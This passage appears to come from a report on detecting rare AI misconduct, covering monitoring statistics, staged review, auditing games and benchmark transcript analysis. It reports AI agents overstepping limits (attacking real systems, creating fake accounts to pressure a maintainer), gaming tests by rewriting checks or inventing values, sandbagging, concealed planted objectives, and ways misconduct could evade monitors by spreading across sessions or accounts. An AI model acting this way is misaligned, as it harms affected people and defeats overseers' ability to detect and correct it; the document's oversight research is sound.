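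Suppose, then, that the monitor is blind to whatever is wrong with the ten bad transcripts, and people have to find them by reading at random. If the base rate is *p*, the chance that one transcript is harmless is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* in a row are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of at least one find, that has to fall to 5 percent:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p*

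The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. With ten bad transcripts in a million, *n* is about 300,000. Reading that many would take 50,000 hours, or 25 people working for a year, and would turn up three bad transcripts on average. If the million contains exactly ten bad transcripts and nobody reads a transcript twice, reading about 259,000 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The readers must also recognise a bad transcript when they see it.

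Medical researchers use the same formula in reverse and call it the rule of three. If none of *n* patients in a trial suffers a side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. Regulators require this calculation for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. A company that reads 1,000 random transcripts and finds nothing wrong can conclude with the same confidence that at most 0.3 percent are bad, or up to 3,000 in a million.

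Reading runs at random works much better when the behaviour is common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran on Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models. The model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. Someone reading eleven of those runs at random would have had a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the nine, without a monitor and without knowing what to look for.

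Knowing where the trouble is likely to be also helps. If all ten bad transcripts come from a group of 10,000 in which the agent had internet access, reading 3,000 from that group at random is enough. That would still take 500 hours, but a team could do it. However, someone may draw the group wrongly and leave out the bad transcripts.

### Cueing

A company can use a cheap monitor to choose what a slower, more careful one examines, and have people read only the alerts that remain. In the transcript example, suppose a language model rereads the 1,009 alerts and keeps 90 percent of the true ones and 1 percent of the false ones. About eight true alerts and ten false ones remain, and a person can read them in three hours instead of 168. The reduction will probably be smaller in practice, because the false alerts are harmless transcripts that looked suspicious enough to trigger the first monitor.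 If the second monitor keeps 10 percent of them, the reading takes 18 hours.

Cueing of this kind was disputed in the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper (2006) argued that software could not find unknown terrorists by searching for patterns in personal data. A test that is right 99 percent of the time would flag three million innocent people in a population of 300 million. Jonas and Harper also thought that attacks were too few and too varied for software to learn what planning one looks like.

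Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, replied that nobody would build such a system with a single test. Investigators would start with a group that had an above-average base rate, screen it with inexpensive tests, and use more expensive methods only on the people who remained. Any appreciable improvement over the base rate would help them decide where to spend their time.

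One of Jonas and Harper's examples supports Taipale on this point. After the attacks, the owner of a data company searched its records on people in America and listed the 1,200 who seemed most threatening. Five of the nineteen hijackers were on the list. Jonas and Harper stress that more than 99 percent of the names were wrong, but a person on the list was roughly 66,000 times as likely to be a hijacker as a person picked at random from the US population. Their better objection is that the owner made the list when the hijackers and their methods were already known. Taipale is right that screening in several stages can solve the problem of false alarms, but it doesn't help when a system's designers don't know what to look for.

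Each stage can also miss true cases. Taipale's remedy was to use every confirmed case to look for others connected to it, including people an earlier stage had passed over. For an AI company, this would mean taking one bad transcript and searching for others from the same model, customer or task. Taipale cited research in which following connections recovered nearly all the missed cases, but the research used model systems, and he said real systems still needed testing.

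Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes using cueing to search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. A first scan looked through 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those, which would have taken people 1.5 million hours at ten minutes per transcript. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

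The search found all four incidents again, but this is only weak evidence that it would have found others. A search that catches half of all incidents would still catch all four one time in sixteen. These four also had the same cause, a configuration error in tests built by the same outside company, so a search that could find one could probably find them all. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it left out a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission while assembling files for METR, an outside evaluation group.

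The cue can also come from a much cruder source than a transcript. AISI discovered the misconduct in its own tests after its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems, which showed people where to look but not what the agents were doing.

### Evidence spread over many records

Sometimes no single record is suspicious enough to trigger an alert. Pramod and colleagues study users who split a harmful request into between three and thirteen parts that each look innocent. An AI agent could spread its misconduct over many sessions in the same way.

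Suppose a monitor gives each record a suspicion score. Harmless records average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and records from a covert project average 0.8. A threshold of 3.09 limits false alarms to 0.1 percent of harmless records, but it flags only about 1 percent of the covert project's records.

Now suppose the monitor adds up the scores of *k* records from the same project. The total suspicion grows in proportion to *k*. If the noise in each record is independent, the random ups and downs partly cancel, and the noise in the total grows only as √*k*. The evidence therefore stands out from the noise by a factor of

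*k ÷ √k = √k*

more than it does in one record. With 25 linked records the factor is five. At the same false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the chance of detection rises from about 1 percent to 82 percent.

This gain disappears if nobody links the records, and it shrinks if they are linked to unrelated ones. If the 25 records are grouped with 225 harmless ones, the chance of detection falls to about 3 percent. Linking therefore needs a reliable key, such as a customer account or a code repository. A patient opponent can try to make the key less reliable, for instance by using many accounts.

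Nor is the noise always independent. A harmless customer with an unusual business may make every one of 25 records look slightly odd. If any two records have a noise correlation of ρ, the factor becomes

*√k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)*

With a correlation of 0.1 between records, 25 records improve detection by a factor of 2.7 instead of five, and no number of records can improve it by more than a factor of about 3.2. The same limit may explain why an animal's eyesight is not much sharper than single nerve cells would allow, according to *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex*.

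Investigators could have found the links among the September 11 hijackers without pattern-seeking software, by starting from a known suspect and following the connections. According to Jonas and Harper, the hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers, a credit card and a frequent flyer number. In March 2000 the CIA learned that one of them, Nawaf al-Hazmi, whom it knew from a terrorist meeting in Malaysia, had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not tell the FBI. His name and address were in the San Diego telephone directory. Taipale, who disagreed with Jonas and Harper about much else, also wanted investigators to follow links from known cases.

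A monitor can have more records to read and still fail to link them. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden task over a series of code changes. Monitors that were only given more of the history failed to catch the task, while one that kept a running account of suspicious signs succeeded.

### Two checks can miss the same thing

Suppose a monitor misses 10 percent of bad transcripts, and a person who reads the same transcripts separately misses 30 percent. If the misses are independent, both miss only 10% × 30% = 3 percent. In general:

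*share missed by both = share the monitor misses × share of those that the reader also misses*

The reader's 30 percent miss rate is an average over all bad transcripts, and the ones the monitor missed are probably harder than average. If the reader misses 70 percent of those, 7 percent of all bad transcripts get past both checks. If the reader misses all of them, 10 percent do, the same as with the monitor alone.

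A person who reads only the monitor's alerts is not a second check in this sense, because a transcript counts as a find only if both the monitor and the reader catch it. The combined detection rate is then 90% × 70% = 63%, so the company misses 37%. Cueing saves reading time but increases misses, which is why Dubois and colleagues recommend also reading a sample of the transcripts that a monitor did not flag.

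Using several AI models as monitors may help less than hoped, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and warned that it could make AI models less effective at overseeing each other.

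Voting doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84 percent of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98 percent of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one. Averaging has a similar problem. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. Averaging 15 models should have reduced the bias by a factor of almost four if their biases had been independent, but on one data set it did not reduce the bias at all.

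These were exam questions and estimates, and models that share errors about Colombian law may not share errors about transcripts. People also share errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers who worked separately still made many of the same mistakes. It argues that people and models probably fail in different ways because they learn from different material, but that this should be measured rather than assumed. A company can also destroy the independence of their errors by how it organises reviews, for example by letting the reader see the monitor's verdict first.

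A company can measure how often the monitor and the reader miss the same transcripts by planting known bad ones among the real ones. If the monitor misses 20 out of 200 and the reader misses 60, both should miss about six if their errors are independent. If both miss 14, the second check adds less protection than the company would expect from independent checks.

### Where the comparison with guerrillas holds

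An AI agent's misconduct, like a guerrilla's supply run, can be rare and look like ordinary activity. An edit to a test file can have an innocent explanation, just as the rice truck did. The same arithmetic of detection therefore applies to monitoring AI.

The comparison also holds for intent. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied why the model had attacked real people during AISI's tests. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that the people were simulated. Such reasoning is more than an army usually gets from an intercept, but the investigators still could not tell from it alone whether the model had made an honest mistake or had found an excuse.

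### What a developer can do that an army cannot

An army struggles to get any record of an opponent who avoids electronics. An article from the Hoover Institution describes how terrorist groups rely on couriers, cash and face-to-face meetings, and how al-Qaeda's leaders stopped using satellite phones that would have given away their location. An AI agent can't send a courier, and its developer can record every token, or word fragment, the model processes. More logging could close most of the remaining gaps in the record.

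Unlike low-technology opponents, AI systems leave a great many records, but the ability to interpret them is scarce. The Pentagon had the same problem in Afghanistan, where sensors produced more data than analysts could process. The argument that technical collection fails because the opponent emits too little therefore hardly applies to a developer that keeps its logs.

A developer can also repeat the event with one fact changed, which an army cannot do with an ambush. Järviniemi and colleagues built simulated copies of the original test and ran the model in them again. A developer could give the agent that altered the billing test the same job 100 times with a note that someone will review all test files, and 100 times without it. If the agent changed the test in five runs with the note and 40 without it, that would be good evidence that it expected people to object. However, a model may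 recognise the rerun as a test and behave differently.

Reruns also address Jonas and Harper's complaint that there are too few attacks to learn from. A developer can stage thousands of examples of misconduct and use them to train a monitor or measure its detection rate. Taipale suggested something similar for terrorism, with experts playing the terrorists, but a developer can use the actual model. Staged examples can't, however, include kinds of misconduct that nobody has thought of.

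Unlike an interrogator with a prisoner, a developer can question many identical copies of a model, none of which has access to the others' answers, and change the wording each time. But the answers may not predict what the model does. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Agreement among a hundred copies is also weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent witnesses, because the copies share the same errors.

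Finally, researchers can look inside the model while it acts. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that while early versions of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, were doing something wrong, researchers detected internal activity that they associated with guilt and shame. This is evidence that the model represented the act as wrong, which the act alone would not reveal. It doesn't establish why the model went ahead, and "guilt" is the researchers' interpretation of a pattern of numbers.

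These advantages belong to whoever holds the model and its records. A customer who rents the model may have only its outputs and tool calls, and a regulator may have only what the company hands over. Both are closer to the army's position, and they have more reason to look for informants.

### Who could play the informant

Users see the results of an agent's work, and the monitor may never connect those results to the transcript. A billing company customer who gets a wrong invoice in 2028 has detected the bad repair without reading the log. Employees may know which warnings a manager has ignored.

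People outside the company can notice an agent when it does something to them. AISI (2026) reports that during its tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic describes another case, in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. Companies that test models for a developer are also well placed to notice. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that one such company, Irregular, found that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website.

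Other models could also act as informants. An agent working on the same project as the billing agent can read everything that agent writes and might report the altered test. But it may have the same blind spots, particularly if it is a copy of the billing agent.

Such sources are most valuable when the monitor misses the misconduct. Suppose the monitor catches none of the ten bad transcripts, but each of the ten cases has a 20 percent chance that somebody notices the result and reports it. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one report is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. People would need to read about 200,000 randomly chosen transcripts to have the same chance of finding at least one of the ten. But relying on reports works only for misconduct that has a visible effect on someone, and, as in Basra, somebody has to sort the real reports from the false ones.

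## Experiments with human and automated examiners

The calculations so far used assumed detection rates. To measure a detection rate, researchers need cases where someone already knows the right answer, and AI systems in ordinary use rarely provide them. One solution is an auditing game, in which one group of researchers trains a model to misbehave in a particular way and other people, or software, try to work out what is wrong with it.

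### One hidden objective, four teams

This line of work began with *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which Samuel Marks and colleagues planted an objective in a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which reused the model, describes how it was trained. The model first trained on invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 errors in reward models. A reward model is software that scores another model's answers during training, in place of a human judge. According to the invented paper, all reward models give high scores to recipes with chocolate and low scores to advice to see a doctor. A second stage of training taught the model to exploit 47 of the 52 errors and conceal that it was doing so.

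The four teams knew none of this. They had to find the odd habits and their common cause, which was that the model did whatever it had learned reward models would score highly. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. Their methods included trick prompts, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can often name. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and it failed. Conversation can reveal a habit such as adding chocolate to recipes, but this team could not examine the model's activations or search for the training documents that explained it.

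The fourth team's failure is weak evidence that access matters, since the team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. Later work makes it more likely that access was the reason. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in a different model, Llama 3.3 70B. They then tried two tricks that need no access to a model's internals, such as having the model write the user's side of the conversation. In the original model, one trick had revealed something about the reward-model errors in 1.2 percent of samples and the other in 11.4 percent, but both revealed almost nothing in the replica. A sparse autoencoder contained a feature that was active when the model exploited the errors, but nobody tested whether a team of auditors would have understood it.

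Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the original model to test a tool that translates activations into English sentences. With it, automated auditors could find the model's objective without the training data that earlier auditors had needed. The tool sometimes invents details, so the researchers trust a theme that recurs across several words more than any single statement. They also changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which is reasonable but favours a tool that supplies such evidence. The tool starts as a copy of the model under examination, so an auditor needs the weights to build it, and a regulator or customer with only a chat window is still in the fourth team's position.

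### Automated investigators

Software can repeat an auditing game as often as researchers like, whereas people can play only once because they then know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that won the Marks game in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so these figures may somewhat overstate its ability. A second kind of agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

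*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, from flattering the user to favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been trained not to admit it. The investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts on each target with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right.

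| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Also batches of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Also batches of chats in which the target wrote the user's part | 53.2% |
| Also batches of answers with a prescribed opening | 51.6% |
| Also results from an automated testing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Also a way to push the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

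In the three best configurations, a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the investigator. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, its success rate fell back to about 35 percent. It never asked the target to continue raw text in two-thirds of the attempts where it could have.

The honesty tool made the investigator's results worse because the target often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. Tools that read activations helped with some targets and hurt with others. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, and with conversation alone the investigator discovered this in one of 16 attempts. When a sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI governance, the investigator asked about AI policy and succeeded in eight. But two of the batch methods succeeded in 15 without looking inside the model.

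The investigator sometimes had the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In one planted behaviour, a model that can't solve a programming problem writes code that returns the answers the tests expect and presents it as a complete solution, much as the billing agent did. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Israel's senior officers similarly had the Hamas attack plan and misjudged it.

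The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all tools, it succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over plain conversation. A stronger investigator would probably do better, but a company can't know in advance which group its own model resembles.

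### Deliberate underperformance

The UK AI Security Institute set a harder task: detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbags may get too few. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the input contained a hidden password, which let the organisers prove that the models had the ability. The other three were harmless, but the organisers gave two of them strange habits, such as double negatives or sudden switches into Greek, to make them look suspicious.

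The examiners, a team of three or four people, had 160 person-hours. They read transcripts themselves and with software, questioned the models, tried different instructions to see whether scores jumped, and ran probes for deception. They classified one of the five models correctly. They judged four to be sandbagging, but only Oak was, so their precision was 25 percent, below the base rate of 40 percent. They missed the other sandbagging model, and wrote that Cedar was the only model they would deploy.

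Their worst mistake concerned Yew, a copy of a small, harmless model, Llama 3.1 8B, that the organisers had padded with layers that did nothing. The examiners had the original model as a harmless reference, but still gave a 95 percent probability that Yew was sandbagging. They probably overstated their certainty, because the rules rewarded confident answers. They expected more of a model of Yew's apparent size, so when it repeated commands that had already failed, they thought it was feigning incompetence. The software that read transcripts made a similar inference about another harmless model. It flagged the model's score of 49.9 percent on a science test as suspicious, as though the model had aimed for half.

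The probes did better than the people. They gave only Cedar consistently high deception scores across many tests, but the examiners weren't sure the probes measured the right thing and gave the scores little weight.

In a second phase the examiners had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. They trained a model on a single correct worked answer from a test and checked whether its score on that test rose sharply. This exposed Cedar and cleared one of the harmless models. But the examiners ran out of time before they could try it on the hacking exercises, the only test on which Oak underperformed, and they withdrew their correct accusation against Oak. They finished with two right out of five, when random guessing would average two and a half. The organisers later ran that check on Oak, and its score rose by about 35 points.

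The method also produced false alarms, since training raised one harmless model's score on the science test by ten points. Taylor and colleagues suggest that training sandbagging away may be more practical than detecting it, because extra training doesn't harm a model that was already honest. The game had only one team of examiners and too few models to yield reliable error rates. In an earlier practice game with simpler models and no decoy habits, the same approach caught one of two sandbaggers and led to no false accusations.

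### A person behind the automated audit

A human examiner did much better in a game at Anthropic in January 2026, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The team trained three models to sabotage the company's own work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations, scored each transcript and wrote a summary report on each model. A researcher who assesses models before real releases then had two hours to decide which were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

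The automated auditor's reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. For the other two, the software had nearly always flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, and some of these contained statements of intent to sabotage. The evidence got lost when the software summarised thousands of transcripts. Suppose 20 out of 2,100 transcripts score 9 for misconduct instead of 2. The average rises by only 0.07, which is easy to miss when the harmless models also misbehave occasionally, as they did here. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

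This is cueing, and it worked because he went back to the individual records. An executive who saw only the summary reports would have approved two saboteurs. But the task was easy in other ways, because the saboteurs had no training in avoiding detection and sabotaged some work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. Comparing average scores with those of the company's released model, which misbehaved less than the two harmless models in the game, would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs.

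### Planted faults and natural ones

All these games use planted faults, and it is unclear whether natural faults are easier or harder to find. Planting a narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internals. A fault that develops gradually over ordinary training may be more diffuse, and tools that read activations might then do worse than they did in AuditBench. On the other hand, the models in the sandbagging game were trained directly to underperform, so they had no need to reason about it. A model that came to sandbag on its own might have to reason in writing about when and how to do it, and an examiner could read that reasoning.

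The examiners also knew there was something to find. In AuditBench every model had a planted behaviour, so "nothing wrong" was never the right answer. *Distill to Detect* (2026) reuses the AuditBench investigator to look for hidden preferences, such as one for owls or for Fanta. The investigator isn't given the topic, but it is told that the target may have a hidden behaviour and instructed to look for a bias in favour of something. Someone who examines a new model before release has no such hint and must also decide when to stop looking. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents a newer method, which reveals hidden behaviours by briefly retraining a small part of the model, so the examiner doesn't have to guess what triggers them. So far it has worked in controlled settings, and nobody has compared it with the other auditing methods.

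False accusations can occur only in games that include innocent models. The examiners in the sandbagging game accused all three of their innocent models, while Anthropic's researcher accused neither of his two. These samples are very small, as is the one in the Marks game, where the 95 percent confidence interval for three successes out of four runs from 19 to 99 percent.

### Model judges and human labels

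Most automated monitors have a narrower task than an auditor. They check one transcript for a certain kind of misconduct. Researchers test such a model, or "judge", by comparing its labels with those of people who read the same transcripts.

On short texts, automated judges agree with a person about as often as a second person would. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people each checked 30 single responses from chatbots for undesirable behaviour. The automated judge agreed with them 86.7 percent of the time, and they agreed with each other 88.9 percent of the time.

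Raw agreement is a poor measure when misconduct is rare, because two readers who always answer "no" agree perfectly. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In EUDAIMONIA it was 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people. *Lies We Can See* (2026) found a similar gap on longer material, which consisted of 48 logs of agents that deceived each other in simulated social situations. Kappa was 0.79 between two people and 0.71 between people and the model. The model's F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the detection rate), was 0.78. If precision and recall were equal, the model would have missed 22 percent of the deceptions that people marked, and people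 would have rejected 22 percent of those it marked.

Results vary with the behaviour and with how carefully the researchers checked the human labels. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) had one of the better checks, in which four experts independently relabelled runs by teams of agents without seeing the judge's label or knowing which model had produced the run. The judge's kappa with the experts' majority vote was between 0.51 and 0.73, depending on the type of error. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) has higher figures, 0.84 to 0.92, but it counted every ambiguous case as agreement with the judge. People also disagree among themselves about long agent runs, which limits how closely a judge can match human opinion. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), three reviewers graded 117 runs, and their agreement rate was about 70 percent on one half of the data and 67 percent on the other.

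Human and automated examiners can disagree widely when the categories are vague. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compares a model's labels with one person's on 56 steps of agent work. The person marked 11 steps as planning and the model marked 22, with a kappa of 0.22, which implies that they agreed on only seven planning steps. If the person was right, the model's recall was 64 percent and its precision 32 percent. By the same standard, the model marked too few steps as retrieval, meaning steps in which the agent looks something up. It marked five to the person's 11, and they agreed on four, for a precision of 80 percent and a recall of 36 percent. With only one human reader, the comparison cannot show which of the two was mistaken.

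Rare violations are the hardest to assess and matter most for oversight. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their instructions, one judge had a kappa of 0.85 for files the agent should not have read, but slightly below zero for damage to the surrounding system and for excessive use of resources. The paper attributes the low scores to the rarity of these violations, which meant that a few disagreements were enough to ruin the score. This is right, but a judge with such a score may still be missing the violations. If a person finds two violations in 100 runs and a judge flags two different runs, they agree on 96 percent of the runs and kappa is −0.02, yet the judge has missed both violations that the person found.

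In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) checked AI judges against human scores and tested their system on planted behaviour. They scored 40 transcripts by hand for how strongly a behaviour was present and compared the scores with those of 11 judges. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, although the researchers had refined its instructions by studying its earlier mistakes. They read the few transcripts on which it and the humans sharply disagreed and found no pattern beyond heavy jargon and borderline cases. Their system also distinguished a model with a planted quirk from the ordinary version for nine quirks out of ten. The exception was self-promotion, where the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much.

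Software's agreement with human examiners is evidence of its accuracy only if the examiners are accurate. In the sandbagging game, human readers and transcript-reading software both found innocent models suspicious, so the software would have scored well in a study of their agreement.

### Searching for what is seldom there

In the study *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for target objects in simulated baggage scans. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, even though the targets were no harder to see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and habit partly explains it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who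 nearly always answer "absent" start giving that answer faster, sometimes before they have seen the target.

Other researchers have since found the effect with many kinds of image. Training doesn't remove it, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* points out that radiologists and American airport screeners show it too. Nor do people miss targets simply because they blink at the wrong moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the target in older vigilance experiments appeared briefly and vanished, but a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A transcript also stays in view until the examiner moves on. In breast screening, only three or four women in every thousand have cancer, but that is still several hundred times the rate of bad transcripts in the earlier example of ten in a million.

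The obvious remedies for missing rare targets mostly fail. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including putting two people on the same search and forcing them to answer more slowly. The only one that helped was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right, but it also produced more false alarms. Money can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found more rare targets when the rewards for different targets were unequal, although prevalence still affected them more strongly than reward did. A company could also add known bad transcripts to a reviewer's pile, as it might do anyway to measure how much its checks overlap, but in breast screening, inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people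 read each scan.

If the same miss rates applied to transcripts, they would strengthen the case for cueing in stages. In the earlier example, one monitor left a reader with 1,009 alerts, nine of them true, which is close to the 1 percent prevalence in the baggage experiment. A reader who misses 30 percent of the true alerts finds about six. A second monitor that leaves eight true alerts and ten false ones raises the prevalence to 44 percent. A reader who then misses 7 percent finds seven or eight, even though the second monitor discarded one true alert. Reading text differs from searching an image, so the exact numbers aren't reliable, but the comparison suggests that filtering out false alerts makes the reader more accurate as well as faster.

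### Deferring to the machine

A human examiner who trusts an automated monitor too much adds little to it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch instruments in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer that pointed out most of the events they had to respond to. When the computer failed to mention an event, these students responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had never had a computer. Students also followed the computer's wrong advice when their instruments contradicted it.

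Experts are less likely to follow a wrong suggestion from an automated system, but they sometimes do. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 40 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of these ratings wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82 percent and 46 percent correctly.

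Software can rely on other software in the same way. The AuditBench investigator did worse with the results of Petri's tests than without them. In attempts where it read Petri's summaries, it asked the target roughly a third as many questions, and in half of these attempts it used those questions to follow up on what Petri had flagged as suspicious. It then missed behaviours that it would normally have found on its own.

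The examiners in the sandbagging experiment made the opposite mistake when they disregarded the probes that pointed to Cedar. They had no record of how often the probes had been right on similar models, so they had no good basis for trusting or dismissing them. Reviewers at an AI company need such a record for their monitor. If they reach their verdicts before they see the monitor's, the company can count how often each was right when the two disagreed.

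## What reading agent transcripts shows that scores do not

Researchers who read the transcripts of ordinary AI agent tests keep finding faults that nobody planted. Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are sets of tasks graded automatically. A coding benchmark, for example, gives the agent a program with a known bug and lets it work until it stops or reaches a limit. A grading program then runs tests on the agent's final code. The run counts as 1 if the code passes and 0 otherwise, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. A run may contain thousands of actions and millions of tokens of reasoning, almost none of which affects the grade.

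### What a pass or fail leaves out

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which scores misled people. Some scores were too high because web agents looked up a benchmark's answers online, coding agents copied the official repair from a later version of the program, or agents rewrote the grading code so that it always reported success. The billing agent would have earned a 1 from any grader that used the agent's altered copy of the tests.

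Other scores were too low. A scoring bug in one benchmark understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percent. Installing missing software packages raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10 percent. AISI underestimated models' hacking ability in one evaluation because some models refused the task or quietly stopped trying, and the grader counted both as failures. This kind of error is serious for a government body that wants to know whether a model can break into computers, because a model that refuses a request may comply when someone words it differently. Wynne and Ududec (2025), in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, urge other testers to look for such problems.

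Runs with the same score can also differ in how much harm they do and in what the agent considered doing. A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets a 0, and so does one that fails because it deleted a whole branch of the code. An agent that considers deceiving its testers and then answers honestly gets the same 1 as an agent that never considered it.

An agent that finds the answer key to a benchmark has shown ability, but people use benchmarks to predict how an agent will do at real work, where there is usually no answer key to find.

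### Searching 2,184 transcripts

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. They then searched 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to check each transcript against a written description, called a rubric. Their first rubrics were simple questions, such as whether the agent took a shortcut, and they refined most of them into detailed decision procedures.

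In eight runs on AssistantBench, which asks questions that require web browsing, agents came across the correct answer in a published copy of the benchmark or in a research paper. One agent had to find the eatery closest to a Connecticut park among those still open at 11 p.m. on Wednesdays. It found the question and its answer, McDonald's, online and noted that the page seemed to be a benchmark for AI systems. It then searched for the restaurant's opening hours to confirm the answer. Another agent found an answer and decided not to use it. A search that counted every visit to such a page as cheating would therefore overcount cheating.

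In CORE-Bench, agents must reproduce published research by running the original code. When the code failed, one agent inserted invented values into the script. In TAU-bench Airline, where the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer, one agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget. Another refunded $200 when its instructions allowed $100.

The search also exposed a fault in TAU-bench itself. The researchers had used an agent program from the benchmark's official code, which showed the model example conversations before each task. Some of these examples were actual test tasks. The researchers discovered this after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and they threw out the scores. The wrong charge and the excessive refund come from these runs, so the agents made such mistakes even with some of the test material in front of them.

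To check Docent, people read samples of the transcripts it had flagged:

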